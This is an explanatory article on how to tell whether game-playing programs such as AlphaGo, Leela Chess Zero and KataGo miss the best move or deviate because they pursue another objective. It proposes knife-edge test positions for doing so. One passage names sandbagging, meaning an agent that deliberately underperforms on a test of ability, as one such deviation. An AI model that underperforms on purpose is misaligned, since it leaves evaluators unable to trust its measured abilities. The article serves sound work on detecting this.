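# Knife-edge test positions for telling deliberate suboptimal play from failure to find the best move

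## Two explanations of a bad move in a game

Programs that play chess or Go sometimes choose moves that a stronger player would reject. Usually the program has missed something, but it can also be maximizing something other than what the observer measures. The two cases look the same on the board. Knife-edge test positions are a proposed way to tell them apart. In these positions, one move is provably best and every alternative is much worse, so playing an alternative is evidence about the program's search or its objective.

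In Go, two players surround territory with stones, and the player with more points at the end wins, by any margin. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that gave up some points for free late in the second game of its match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Many commentators called the move a mistake, though AlphaGo went on to win the game. In notes written after each game, Irpan (2016) proposed that either the search had missed that the move lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, or it had found that the move raised that chance, perhaps by forcing a sequence of replies that left less uncertainty on the board. Irpan called the second explanation "consolidation" and thought it much more likely, since AlphaGo won and programs of its kind are strongest in the endgame. That is a sensible bet, but a program with a large enough lead would also win after a real mistake.

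Expert analysis does not always settle such cases. The professional player Fan Hui wrote commentaries for DeepMind on games that AlphaGo played against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, he judged White's move 126 in one of them a plain mistake because it lost territory and gained nothing. Ten moves later, White seemed to give points away again, but after several hours of analysis Fan and two world champions found variations in which the move made up the loss. Move 126 may also have had a purpose that nobody found.

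### What makes a move bad

In a game without chance or hidden information, every position has a *game-theoretic value*, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. We find it by working backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Suppose White is to move near the end of a Go game and has three possible moves. Black has two possible replies to each, and then the game ends.

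| White's move | After Black's better reply | After Black's weaker reply | Value with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White wins by 5 | White wins by 9 | Win |
| B | White wins by 1 | White wins by 3 | Win |
| C | White loses by 2 | White wins by 30 | Loss |

A perfect Black always finds the better reply, so A and B win for White and C loses. Since White can choose A or B, the position is a win for White. C is an *outcome error*, a move that worsens the game-theoretic value for the player who makes it. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used this definition in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* to study millions of human chess moves. They preferred it to a chess engine's rankings because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, and then it is hard to say why the lower-ranked move is a mistake. Nobody can compute the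 exact value of most chess positions, so they used only positions with at most six pieces, for which endgame tablebases list the exact result. They also left out positions that were already lost, since no move can make those worse.

Move B gives up four points but keeps the win, which makes it a *slack move*. Whether it is worse than A depends on the objective, so "the best move" has no definite meaning until someone states one. White has two best moves, A and B, if only the result counts, but A alone is best if points count.

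### How an AlphaZero-type agent chooses a move

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from programs built like AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained to play chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. AlphaZero has a neural network with two outputs. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at where the good moves are. The *value network* gives a single number, an estimate of the final result. (In AlphaZero these are two outputs of one network, though the literature often treats them as two.)

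Neither output picks the move. That is the job of *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which explores continuations selectively. For every move *a* in a position *s* the search stores the policy network's probability *P(s,a)*, the number of visits so far *N(s,a)*, and the average value *Q(s,a)* of the positions it has evaluated below that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest score. In its standard form the score is

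*Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))*

where *N(s)* is the total number of visits to the position and *k* is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well. The right-hand term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has so far neglected. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and that value enters the averages of all the moves on the way there.

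This continues until the *search budget*, the number of simulations or positions allowed, runs out. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, then plays the most visited move, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). In training games, Leela instead adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of the search and picks its move at random, roughly in proportion to the visits. An odd move in a training game may result from this randomness, so a test should use the settings for real play.

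AlphaZero's search is sparse. Silver and colleagues report that it examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a conventional engine, examined 70 million. AlphaZero relies on its networks to select the right positions, so a good move that they give a low probability may get very few visits.

Training works from the results of games that the program plays against itself. Each finished game yields a number *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

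*l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²*

The first term pulls the value estimate *v* towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities *p* towards the search's visit proportions *π*, and the third discourages large parameters. None of the terms includes the margin of victory, so a win by half a point and a win by forty both count as +1.

Such an agent's strength depends heavily on whether the search is running. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes an AlphaZero agent that played optimally with search. When the experimenters replayed its games with moves drawn straight from the policy network, its performance dropped considerably. In one position, the policy network picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss. It is therefore unclear what it means for such an agent to "know" the best move, and a claim that it knew a better move should specify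 which part of the agent the claim refers to.

### Whose objective?

Three things go by the name of the agent's objective, and they can differ.

One is the designer's account of what the program is for. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, as DeepMind's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017) records. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo tries to maximize its probability of winning, not its margin, as VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reported.

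Another is the reward used in training. AlphaGo's closely matches Hassabis's description, but a designer can choose a different reward, and the best move may change with it. KataGo, another Go program, adds a term for the score to the usual term for winning, to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Rewarding raw points would be simpler, but *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a small chance of a huge win can then outweigh a near-certain narrow one. A move that wins by 40.5 points one time in five and loses by half a point the other four times averages 7.7 points, so this reward would favour it over a guaranteed half-point win.

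Finally, an observer can infer from the moves an objective that the agent *appears* to serve, and this is where people go wrong most easily. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning will give up points for safety when that helps it win, and will also give them up when it makes no difference. A run of half-point wins looks like a preference for narrow margins, or like caution, which is how VentureBeat's headline described it, but the reward contains no term for either.

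### Failure to find, and deviation by objective

A *failure to find* is a deviation that occurs because the agent's network or search did not identify the best move. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a clear example from Leela Chess Zero. The policy network gave a losing move 50.4% probability, although the value network correctly rated the position after the winning move as very favourable. More search often corrects such errors, but not always. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions in a chess puzzle without finding the forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5% followed from a single first move that was not part of the forced mate. Leela found the mate only after the testers played the correct first move for it.

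An *objective-driven deviation* is a move that looks worse to the observer but is at least as good by the agent's own objective. There are at least four kinds, and the example tree can include all of them.

An agent that cares only about the result may play B out of indifference, because A and B are worth the same to it. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) traces AlphaGo's loose endgame moves to its win-or-lose reward, which leaves it unable to tell good moves from poor ones when the probability of winning is very close to 0 or 1.

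An agent may also play C to exploit a weak opponent. Suppose that it maximizes its average margin and that Black picks the weaker reply with probability *q*, whichever move White plays. Then A is worth 5 + 4*q* points on average and C is worth 32*q* − 2, so C is better once *q* exceeds one quarter. Against a perfect opponent, C loses. Anderson and colleagues mention a milder form, speculative play, in which a player choosing between two drawn positions picks the one where the opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

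Other agents have a different goal. Irpan's consolidation is an example, since the move is worse in points but better in winning chances. Another example would be a program that took a draw to end the game quickly because it was trained to prefer short games.

The last kind is deliberate underperformance, in which the agent identifies the best move but plays a worse one because a poor result serves its objective. On a test of ability, this is called *sandbagging*. An ordinary AlphaZero-type agent receives −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, so its reward gives it no reason to lose. It would need further training or instruction before deliberate underperformance became a plausible explanation.

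But C also fits a failure to find the best move. A search that looked only at Black's weaker reply would score C as a win by 30 and play it as the best move it had found.

### Why the averages do not help

Win rate, the obvious measure, is nearly useless here. An agent that always plays B wins exactly as many games as one that always plays A. Even when deviations lose games, win rate doesn't show why, because a program that loses one game in ten by overlooking a certain tactic has the same record as one that loses one in ten on purpose.

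Average move accuracy, the mean loss per move against some reference, does a little better but fails in a similar way. Suppose two agents play ten positions like the one in the table. One plays B every time and loses four points in each. The other plays perfectly in nine and loses forty points in the last by missing the best move. Both average four points lost per move, though the first may just be indifferent to points and the second has a flaw in its search. The unit also matters. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that the expected score can stay constant and close to even through a game while the win rate drifts to an extreme. A grader who counts points and one who counts win probability can therefore disagree about which moves were bad.

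A steady evaluation by the agent does not show which explanation is right, because it can follow either a harmless move or a blunder that the value network has not detected. In the fifth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 after which a whole group of its stones died. Fan, in *Challenge Match*, found in the data that AlphaGo's estimated win rate had barely changed, and ten moves later it was above 70%. That looks like a sound sacrifice, although Fan thought that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. In the fourth game, as Irpan tells it, AlphaGo answered wrongly at move 79, but its estimate fell only around move 87, by which time AlphaGo was starting to lose.

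A *knife-edge position* is meant to separate the two explanations. It has a known best move and a large *value gap*, meaning a large difference between the best and second-best moves under a stated objective. This is a working definition, not an established term. The nearest equivalent in Anderson and colleagues' data is a position where exactly one legal move preserves the result, and such positions are common in real endgames. The working definition adds the stated objective and the size of the gap.

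The example tree is not a knife-edge position for an agent that only wants to win, because A and B are equally good for it. Removing B would make it one, since every move except A would then lose to correct play. Indifference could no longer explain a deviation from A. If the agent played C, either it failed to find A or C served some other objective.

But a large gap does not make the best move easy to see. Anderson and colleagues found that in chess positions with a single correct move, people erred more often as the number of wrong moves grew. A deviation in a knife-edge position therefore means little until we know how well the same agent plays in *control positions*, which are about as difficult but in which no candidate objective favors deviating.

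## Moves that cost the agent nothing by its own measure

To tell whether an agent missed a better move or avoided it, a tester must first rule out that the agent is *indifferent* between the two moves, meaning that they have the same value under its objective. In the example tree, an agent whose only objective is to win is indifferent between A and B. Its choice then depends on other differences between the moves, such as the policy network's probabilities or small errors in the value estimates.

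### How the search breaks a tie

When two moves have the same average value *Q*, the search formula selects the move with the larger exploration term, which keeps the two terms roughly equal. Visits therefore end up roughly proportional to the policy network's probabilities. If the policy network gives a slow win 75% and a quick win 25%, the slow win gets about three quarters of the visits and the agent plays it. Training does not correct this, because the policy network learns to reproduce the visit proportions.

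Value estimates are rarely exactly equal, but a search can act only on differences that are large enough for its budget. Suppose that the estimates are 1.00 for the quick win and 0.99 for the slow one, with the same probabilities as before and *k* = 1.5. If the estimates stay fixed, the quick win catches up in visits when

√N = 2k · (0.75 − 0.25) / (1.00 − 0.99) = 150

which takes 22,500 simulations. With a budget of a few hundred, the agent plays the slow win as though the moves were tied. So two moves are "nearly equal" for an agent when the difference is smaller than the errors in its estimates, or too small to change the most visited move within its search budget.

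In Go, extra points lose their value to such an agent as the result becomes certain. Morandin and colleagues modelled the probability *p* of winning with *x* bonus points as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the expected lead and β measures how certain that lead is. One more point raises *p* by roughly β · p(1 − p). That is 0.25β in an even game but only about 0.01β at *p* = 0.99, or 25 times less. The same holds at *p* = 0.01, so an agent that maximizes *p* should play loosely in hopeless positions as well as in won ones.

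When a slack move is riskier, an agent that is indifferent to its margin of victory may choose differently from one that prefers narrow wins. Suppose one move wins by 20 points with probability 0.97 and another wins by half a point with probability 0.95. An agent that maximizes its chance of winning chooses the first move because it is safer, while an agent that prefers narrow wins may accept the extra risk and choose the second.

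An agent indifferent to its margin of victory can also win by a lot, since nothing in its objective discourages large wins. SAI, the Go program that Morandin and colleagues trained on a 9×9 board, has a setting that ignores points. Three strong versions of SAI used it against a much weaker one, and their wins averaged 17.4 points as Black and 7.5 as White. The opponent's mistakes account for some of that margin, but an agent aiming for narrow wins could have given those points back.

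### A finishing move in Hex

The clearest test of indifference comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling cells. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with a chain of stones, and White by connecting the left and right. Hex has no draws and no margins of victory, so the only way to play a won game worse and still win is to win more slowly. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) studies an AlphaZero agent on a 9×9 board. As Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. The agent's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, however long the game took.

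On a board that the experimenters built by hand, Black could win at once by completing the chain. Black could also win one turn later by playing a different cell that left two ways to complete the chain, because White could block only one of them. MoHex takes the immediate win because its programmers hard-coded a rule for connecting the winner's stones. The AlphaZero agent's search favoured the slower move in a majority of 100 runs on this board.

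The agent probably didn't fail to find the winning move. That move ends the game, so the search can evaluate it without reading further, and its value was 1. The search also gave it a high probability, though not the highest. The agent's standard search covered only 64 nodes, far too few for a small difference in value to change its choice if the policy network favours the slower move.

Another position came from a game the agent played against itself. Black already had a guaranteed connection from top to bottom. Six moves brought the end closer, while a seventh made no real difference. Every possible move had an estimated value above 0.99. Lovering and colleagues had the agent play on from this position 100 times, and in 49 of those games it took more moves than it needed. If the agent picked moves at random in proportion to how often its search visited them, as such agents do in training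 games, some of those 49 games were longer because of that randomness.

A slow win does not show whether the agent could have used the quick method if it had needed to. The experimenters therefore built 100 *forced* positions for each of seven patterns that help a player connect. In these positions, the opponent's chain was so close to completion that one wrong reply would lose. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win. When the experimenters left the opponent's chain unconnected, so that slower wins remained available, the agent passed the tests less often. The network was the same in both versions, so lack of skill does not easily explain the difference.

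But adding the opponent's chain may have made the right cell easier to find as well as more important. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all the forced positions could be read as tests of whether the agent interrupts a chain that is about to win. A better-matched pair would have the same visible threat on both boards and differ only in whether a slower win exists.

Lovering and colleagues suggest that indifference may also explain AlphaGo's slack move in the second game against Lee Sedol, move 167 of 211. Under Irpan's explanation, consolidation, the move improved AlphaGo's chances of winning. AlphaGo's estimates for the competing moves would help to decide between these explanations. An experiment on another program in another game cannot replace those estimates.

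### Leela Zero's lost points

Go is scored in points, so slack play shows up in the margin. AlphaGo is not publicly available, so in July 2019 Morandin and colleagues tested Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games. They compared it with SAI, another Go program, set to seek high scores. Each program played 200 games as White against the same weaker version of SAI, which was still stronger than a strong amateur.

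The experimenters randomly sampled 20 wins by each program, shuffled them and replaced the programs' names with anonymous labels. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4 dan and 3 dan, independently reviewed all 40 games. They estimated the final scores and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

| | Leela Zero | SAI seeking points |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 200 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Games assessed | 20 | 20 |
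| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Games without suboptimal moves | 11 (55%) | 18 (90%) |

Leela Zero gave up points without losing a game, as expected if it was indifferent to the margin of victory. The difference in margins looks robust, because the assessors' scores differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the margins were still 6.0 and 15.0 in the 32 games that both assessors thought they had scored reliably.

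The labels for suboptimal moves are less reliable. The experimenters report how closely the assessors agreed on scores but not on these labels. The assessors were also judging programs much stronger than themselves. Fan Hui and two world champions needed hours to explain one apparent giveaway by AlphaGo, and two amateurs with 40 games to assess could easily have missed something similar. Removing the programs' names also did not hide the winning margin, and an assessor who has just counted a half-point win may look harder for wasted points.

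The sample is also small. Morandin and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.013 for the difference in labels. If the assessors had overlooked a suboptimal move in just two more of SAI's games, the same test would give about 0.09, which most researchers would not call significant. Even perfect labels would show only that a move lost points, not whether the program had seen a way to keep them.

### Slow wins in chess

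In chess, slack play produces long, aimless wins. A user raised the subject on the Leela Chess Zero forum in April 2020, in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020). Dietrich Kappe, who had trained special endgame networks for the program, replied that its results were already good and the games "just ugly". Another user explained that Leela gives pieces away when its evaluation indicates that this won't hurt the result.

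Other participants thought the problem was real weakness. One reported that Leela had solved 64 of 100 endgame problems, against 97 for Stockfish, and that it sometimes drew won games. Another replied that the Leela network in that test was probably more than a year old. So Leela may have been indifferent in some endgames and mistaken in others, and users could not reliably tell which from how the moves looked.

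The neural network may not be the only cause. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), a thread on a computer chess forum, one participant recalled that a version of the engine Komodo with Monte Carlo tree search also took longer than necessary to finish won endgames. Its developers had apparently blamed the combination of tree search and endgame tablebases. Another participant suggested that using tablebases that count the moves to checkmate would make the habit less noticeable. That fits the tie-breaking account, since a tablebase that lists only wins, draws and losses gives exact information but leaves all winning moves tied.

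Leela's developers tried to break the tie with a new network output. Version 0.25 of the program, called Lc0 for short, added a "moves left head" that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). The prediction is measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one player (Haque, 2021). The developers hoped that the search would use it to choose shorter wins and reduce "shuffling". They also considered using it in training games, so that the network itself would learn to prefer quicker wins.

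The announcement lists intended uses and gives no results, because the developers were only starting to train networks with the new output. A user in 123's thread recalled that earlier attempts to make endgames look better had made Leela's play less effective.

Leela Zero's training ended in February 2021, so its play is unlikely to have changed since. The forum complaints about Leela Chess Zero date from April to June 2020, within weeks of the moves-left announcement, so they are poor evidence about later versions. None of the studies here measured a 2025 or 2026 release of any program, so anyone testing one should first count how often it wastes points or time in won positions.

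### Rewarding points or speed

If indifference causes slack play, then making points or speed count should reduce it. KataGo's developer made points count in Go. A commenter in an online discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* describes KataGo's objective as roughly the probability of winning plus a small number ε times the score difference. With ε = 0.001, KataGo would give up at most one percentage point of winning probability to gain ten points, and it would choose the higher-scoring of two moves with equal winning probability. The real formula is more complicated, and *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) describes the score reward as a curve tuned by hand.

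According to the commenter, this term helps KataGo avoid the slack moves common in AlphaGo and Leela Zero. But observers can easily see slack where there is none. In the same discussion, one participant noticed that KataGo left dead enemy stones on the board and concluded that it was not maximizing its points. Another replied that capturing those stones gains nothing under the rules KataGo used in training.

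Tuning a score term by hand means deciding how much winning probability a point or a saved move is worth. Schmidt and colleagues avoided that decision by ranking the outcomes, with quick wins at the top and quick losses at the bottom. After each training game, the agent's reward depended on the share of recent games with a worse outcome. A result better than 80% of them would give a reward of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

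They tested this on a small game in which each player has one chess king on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the opposite end, and the game is a draw after 180 plies. Some agents learned from this ranking, and others from the usual reward for a win, draw or loss. They then matched each agent against a perfect player.

The agents with the usual reward took a long time to stop choosing moves that preserved the win in theory but delayed it until the game timed out as a draw. Slack moves that are harmless one at a time can add up to a lost win. If the move limit counts as part of the position, one of those delays must have been an outcome error, a failure to account for the limit rather than indifference between winning moves.

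The same agents also defended badly in lost positions, even at the end of training. An agent that preferred long games would have held out as long as it could. Indifference to game length explains both habits, because every win was worth +1 to these agents and every loss −1. The agents trained on the ranking learned to win quickly, but their networks also had to predict how many moves remained, so they gained new knowledge along with the new reward.

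In Go, changing the training reward has altered skill much more. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict the final score instead of the winner. After 1.4 million games against itself, it was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, so it would be expected to win fewer than one in 5,000 games against it. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In balanced positions, it repeatedly lost by trying to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win. If a program like this plays fewer slack moves than Leela Zero, we learn little about why Leela Zero plays them, because the two programs differ in skill as well as objective.

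It is better to keep the network fixed and change only what the search maximizes, which SAI makes possible. In its point-seeking mode, the search maximizes the average probability of winning over a range of imagined handicaps, from none to one large enough to make the current position even. Extra points raise this average even when the actual game is practically won. Morandin and colleagues tried several versions of this mode, including one that switches on only when the estimated chance of winning exceeds 70%. The table shows the results of three strong networks against the weakest opponent, with margins averaged over the games they won.

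| What the search maximized | Wins as Black | Margin as Black | Wins as White | Margin as White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning probability only | 97.2% | 17.4 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Points included above 70% | 96.7% | 33.0 | 95.8% | 21.3 |
| Points always included | 89.7% | 27.2 | 96.5% | 16.6 |

When points counted only above 70%, the networks gained about 14 to 16 points per win, while their win rate fell by no more than 1.4 percentage points. They had therefore been able to find those points all along. This is the best evidence here that slack play can come from indifference, and it doesn't depend on judging individual moves. When the loser resigned, SAI estimated the final score itself, but an expert player checked the method on 20 games.

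Including points in every position reduced Black's wins more. They fell to 89.7% against the weakest opponent, and from 30.0% to 11.5% against an equally strong one. So a change to the search can also affect playing strength, and such comparisons are most informative in positions that are already nearly won.

SAI's networks can switch to playing for points because they learned to estimate the score during training. Leela Zero's network estimates only the chance of winning, and its training never rewarded larger wins. It may therefore give no weight to extra points and also be bad at finding them. To tell how much each contributes to lost points, a tester would have to make those points decide the game, for instance by changing the *komi*, the compensation that White receives for moving second.

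## Worse moves chosen to exploit a fallible opponent

Indifference cannot explain why an agent that cares about the result would play a move that turns a draw into a loss. Such a move is an outcome error, but it may still be *speculative play*, which means choosing a move that is worse against perfect defence because it has a higher expected result against an opponent who makes mistakes.

Suppose a chess player can either force a draw or set a trap that wins if the opponent falls into it and loses otherwise. Chess scores a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so the trap averages *p* points, where *p* is the probability that the opponent falls into it. The trap is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 0.5, and the draw is better when *p* is below 0.5. Against an opponent who falls into it 70% of the time, the trap averages 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the draw.

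The threshold changes if the player values draws differently. Someone who must win the last game of a tournament gains nothing from a draw, so even a trap that works 5% of the time is worth trying. The threshold also depends on how the opponent plays after the safe move. If the opponent would lose the drawn position 20% of the time, the safe move is worth 0.6 points, and the trap has to work more than 60% of the time.

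An agent that plays a losing trap may have missed the refutation, or it may have seen the refutation and judged correctly that the trap was worth the risk. It may also have seen the refutation but overestimated the chance that this opponent would miss it.

### Jansen's endgame experiments

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, worked out when speculation pays. His model has a player who knows the exact value of every position and an opponent who errs with probability *p*. The player predicts whether the opponent will err after each move, and a prediction is wrong with probability *e*. Let *c* be what the speculative move concedes and *m* what an opponent's mistake costs. Speculation then beats optimal play on average when

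m / c > (p + e − 2ep)(1 − p − e + 2ep) / ((1 − 2e) · p(1 − p))

With perfect predictions the right-hand side equals 1, so the opponent's mistake only has to lose more than the concession gives up. As *e* approaches one half, the predictions become useless and the required ratio grows without limit. The ratio also grows when the opponent almost never errs, or errs so often that they would probably err after the best move too.

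Jansen applied this to the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen normally wins, but the win is hard for people, and the defender can draw by lasting 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, the attackers erred on about one move in three, and each error lengthened the win by 2.24 moves on average. With those figures, the formula supports conceding one move only if fewer than about 26% of the predictions are wrong. Jansen estimated that his programs mispredicted between 15% and 40% of the time, so their error rate could fall on either side of that limit.

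He then had people play the queen's side against programs that defended with the rook. Every program could look up the exact number of moves to a loss in an endgame tablebase. The optimal programs always chose a move that delayed the loss as long as possible. The speculative programs could choose a move that lost a few moves sooner to reach a position that people would find difficult. They chose these moves on the assumption that people like to give check and make threats, and rarely find quiet moves that leave the defender with no good reply.

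The table shows how many moves the attackers lost per turn, on average. The last column subtracts what the speculative program conceded.

| Largest concession allowed | Attackers' loss against optimal play | Attackers' loss against speculative play | Net of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| 3 moves | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.99 |

Speculation made the attackers err more, but the programs' concessions outweighed the gain in the first row and cancelled almost all of it in the second. Each row averages only five results, one of them from a chess computer, and the second row counts one master twice, before and after studying the endgame. A third program, which could concede only one move, did better against two weaker players and slightly worse against that master. Jansen acknowledged that the experiments were not statistically conclusive, and in the journal version (Jansen,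 1993) claimed only that speculative play may perform better overall.

In one example, the program's king was in check and had two reasonable moves. One lost in 19 moves and the other in 18, and the program chose the one that lost in 18. The slower-losing move would have given the attacker five best replies, all with immediate threats. After the move the program chose, the only best reply was a quiet king move. The attacker, an International Master, made a threat with the queen instead and then needed 22 moves to win.

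The program cannot have failed to find the better move, because it had the exact values of both. An observer without access to the program could easily have called its choice a mistake. Both moves lost, so the choice was not an outcome error. A defender who speculates in a lost position risks only a quicker loss. Even so, *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, a later model of imperfect endgame players, implies that speculative defence stops being useful once the attacker is competent enough.

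### Leela's contempt setting

Jansen's method needs exact values, which nobody has for most chess positions. In July 2023, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* introduced Leela Chess Zero's *contempt* setting, which uses the network's estimates instead.

Leela's network estimates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. To calibrate the program's adjustment, the user first enters the draw rate that the network predicts for the starting position, which was about 58% for the strong networks of the time. The user then enters a playing strength and a contempt value, which is the rating difference between the players. Both use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%.

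During the search, Leela shifts the estimates towards the stronger side. It also widens or narrows the spread of results, because weaker players produce fewer draws. It then includes the adjusted estimates in each move's average value *Q* and continues the search as usual.

A simplified calculation shows how this can change the move. Suppose that the assumed rating difference doubles the weight of a win and halves the weight of a loss, after which the program rescales the three numbers to add up to 100%. (Leela's real formula is more complicated.)

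| Move | Original win/draw/loss | Expected score | Adjusted win/draw/loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5/90/5% | 0.50 | 10/88/2% | 0.54 |
| Sharp | 25/45/30% | 0.48 | 45/41/14% | 0.66 |

The sharp move is slightly worse between equal players but much better against a weaker opponent, because it leads to more games that the stronger player can win.

The setting does not change the policy network's probabilities, so a short search may still return Leela's usual move. The developers recommend searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions in the search tree). Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* explains that a low assumed strength does not make Leela overlook tactics. Another option displays an objective evaluation while Leela still uses the adjusted one to choose its move.

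A tester who compares versions of Leela may describe a different opponent without noticing, because version 0.31 corrected the rating model. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, grandmaster Sadler describes telling Leela that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for openings that maximize its winning chances. In his videos, he entered ratings of 2700 and 2300 and set contempt to half strength. The Leela Chess Zero project later calculated that, under the corrected model, these settings were roughly equivalent to a 2300 player facing a 1950 player with contempt at full strength.

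### Playing without a knight

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In November 2023, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero's developers put LeelaKnightOdds, a version that starts without a knight, on the chess website Lichess. A player who is a knight ahead should win with accurate play, so Leela can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives the contempt value as 500, the difference between the assumed ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human.

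About three months and 1,800 games later, the developers had lowered the contempt value to 450. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates the program's strength when it starts without a knight, using the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Speed | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid (5 minutes or more, plus at least 5 seconds a move) | about 200 | About 2630 FIDE |
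| Blitz (3 to 5 minutes, plus 2 or 3 seconds a move) | about 140 | About 2700 FIDE |
| Bullet (1 minute, plus 1 second a move) | about 180 | 178 wins, 2 draws, no losses |

These are grandmaster-level results from a losing start, but they don't isolate the effect of contempt, because the developers report no matching games with it switched off. Fast games also help the side giving odds, since extra thinking time benefits the weaker player more.

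Later versions built part of the assumption about the opponent into the network. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the developers fine-tuned it on games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. White was always the stronger player in those games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when Black gives the odds, the program has to swap the colours before the network evaluates a position. Setting contempt to zero would probably not make such a network evaluate positions as if the players were equally strong.

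The handicaps have since grown. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) offers titled players a prize for beating the program when it starts with neither knight and each side has three minutes. The organizer expected that only a grandmaster of about 2700 strength would win it.

### Search-contempt

A longer search can make ordinary contempt less effective, because the search finds better replies for the simulated opponent as it visits more positions and no longer assumes the opponent will make mistakes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) limits how well that simulated opponent can play.

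On Leela's own turns, the search follows the usual formula. On the opponent's turns, it does so only until it has visited the position a fixed number of times. After that, it picks replies at random, in proportion to the visits each had received by then. Suppose the limit is five visits, and the search has tried the losing reply three times and the refutation twice. From then on, the simulated opponent plays the refutation 40% of the time, however strong the refutation turns out to be. The trap from the first example would then be worth 0.6, more than the draw. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the refutation, and the trap's value would fall towards 0.

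Joshi tested both searches in games where Leela started without its queen, always against the same opponent.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Extra nodes eventually made Leela worse at beating this opponent with ordinary search, but kept helping with search-contempt. Joshi does not state how many games the percentages come from, but also reports that the odds programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a member of the team that runs the programs also credits search-contempt with a major boost.

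The same assumption leads to weaker moves in ordinary chess. When two copies of Leela play each other using ordinary search with little randomness, almost all games are draws. With search-contempt at a limit of one visit, wins and losses outnumber draws by more than 2.5 to 1. In one game, the position was about even and ordinary search preferred a rook move, but search-contempt with a limit of five visits pushed a pawn. The network rated the resulting position at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, but Joshi gives its objective value as −0.82, which is close to lost.

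It is hard to say whether the pawn push was a failure to find the best move. Jansen's program had an exact measure of how much it was conceding, but search-contempt never calculates the full loss, because the frozen proportions stop the search from concentrating on the best reply. The same network avoided the push under ordinary search, so the error came from the assumption about the opponent, not from a general inability to find the better move.

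### The opponent-information test

These settings suggest a direct test for speculative play. The tester keeps the position, network and search budget fixed and changes only what the agent is told about its opponent. In the position with the safe draw and the trap, the explanations predict the following moves.

| Explanation | Strong opponent | Weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative play | Draw | Trap |
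| Failure to find the refutation | Trap | Trap |
| Fixed belief that every opponent is weak | Trap | Trap |

A switch from the draw to the trap is good evidence of speculation. The evidence is stronger if the tester tries several ratings and the switch comes near the point where the trap starts to score better on average than the draw. Finding that point requires data on how often players at each rating miss the refutation. A control position, where one move is best against every opponent, would show whether the rating setting disrupts the search in general.

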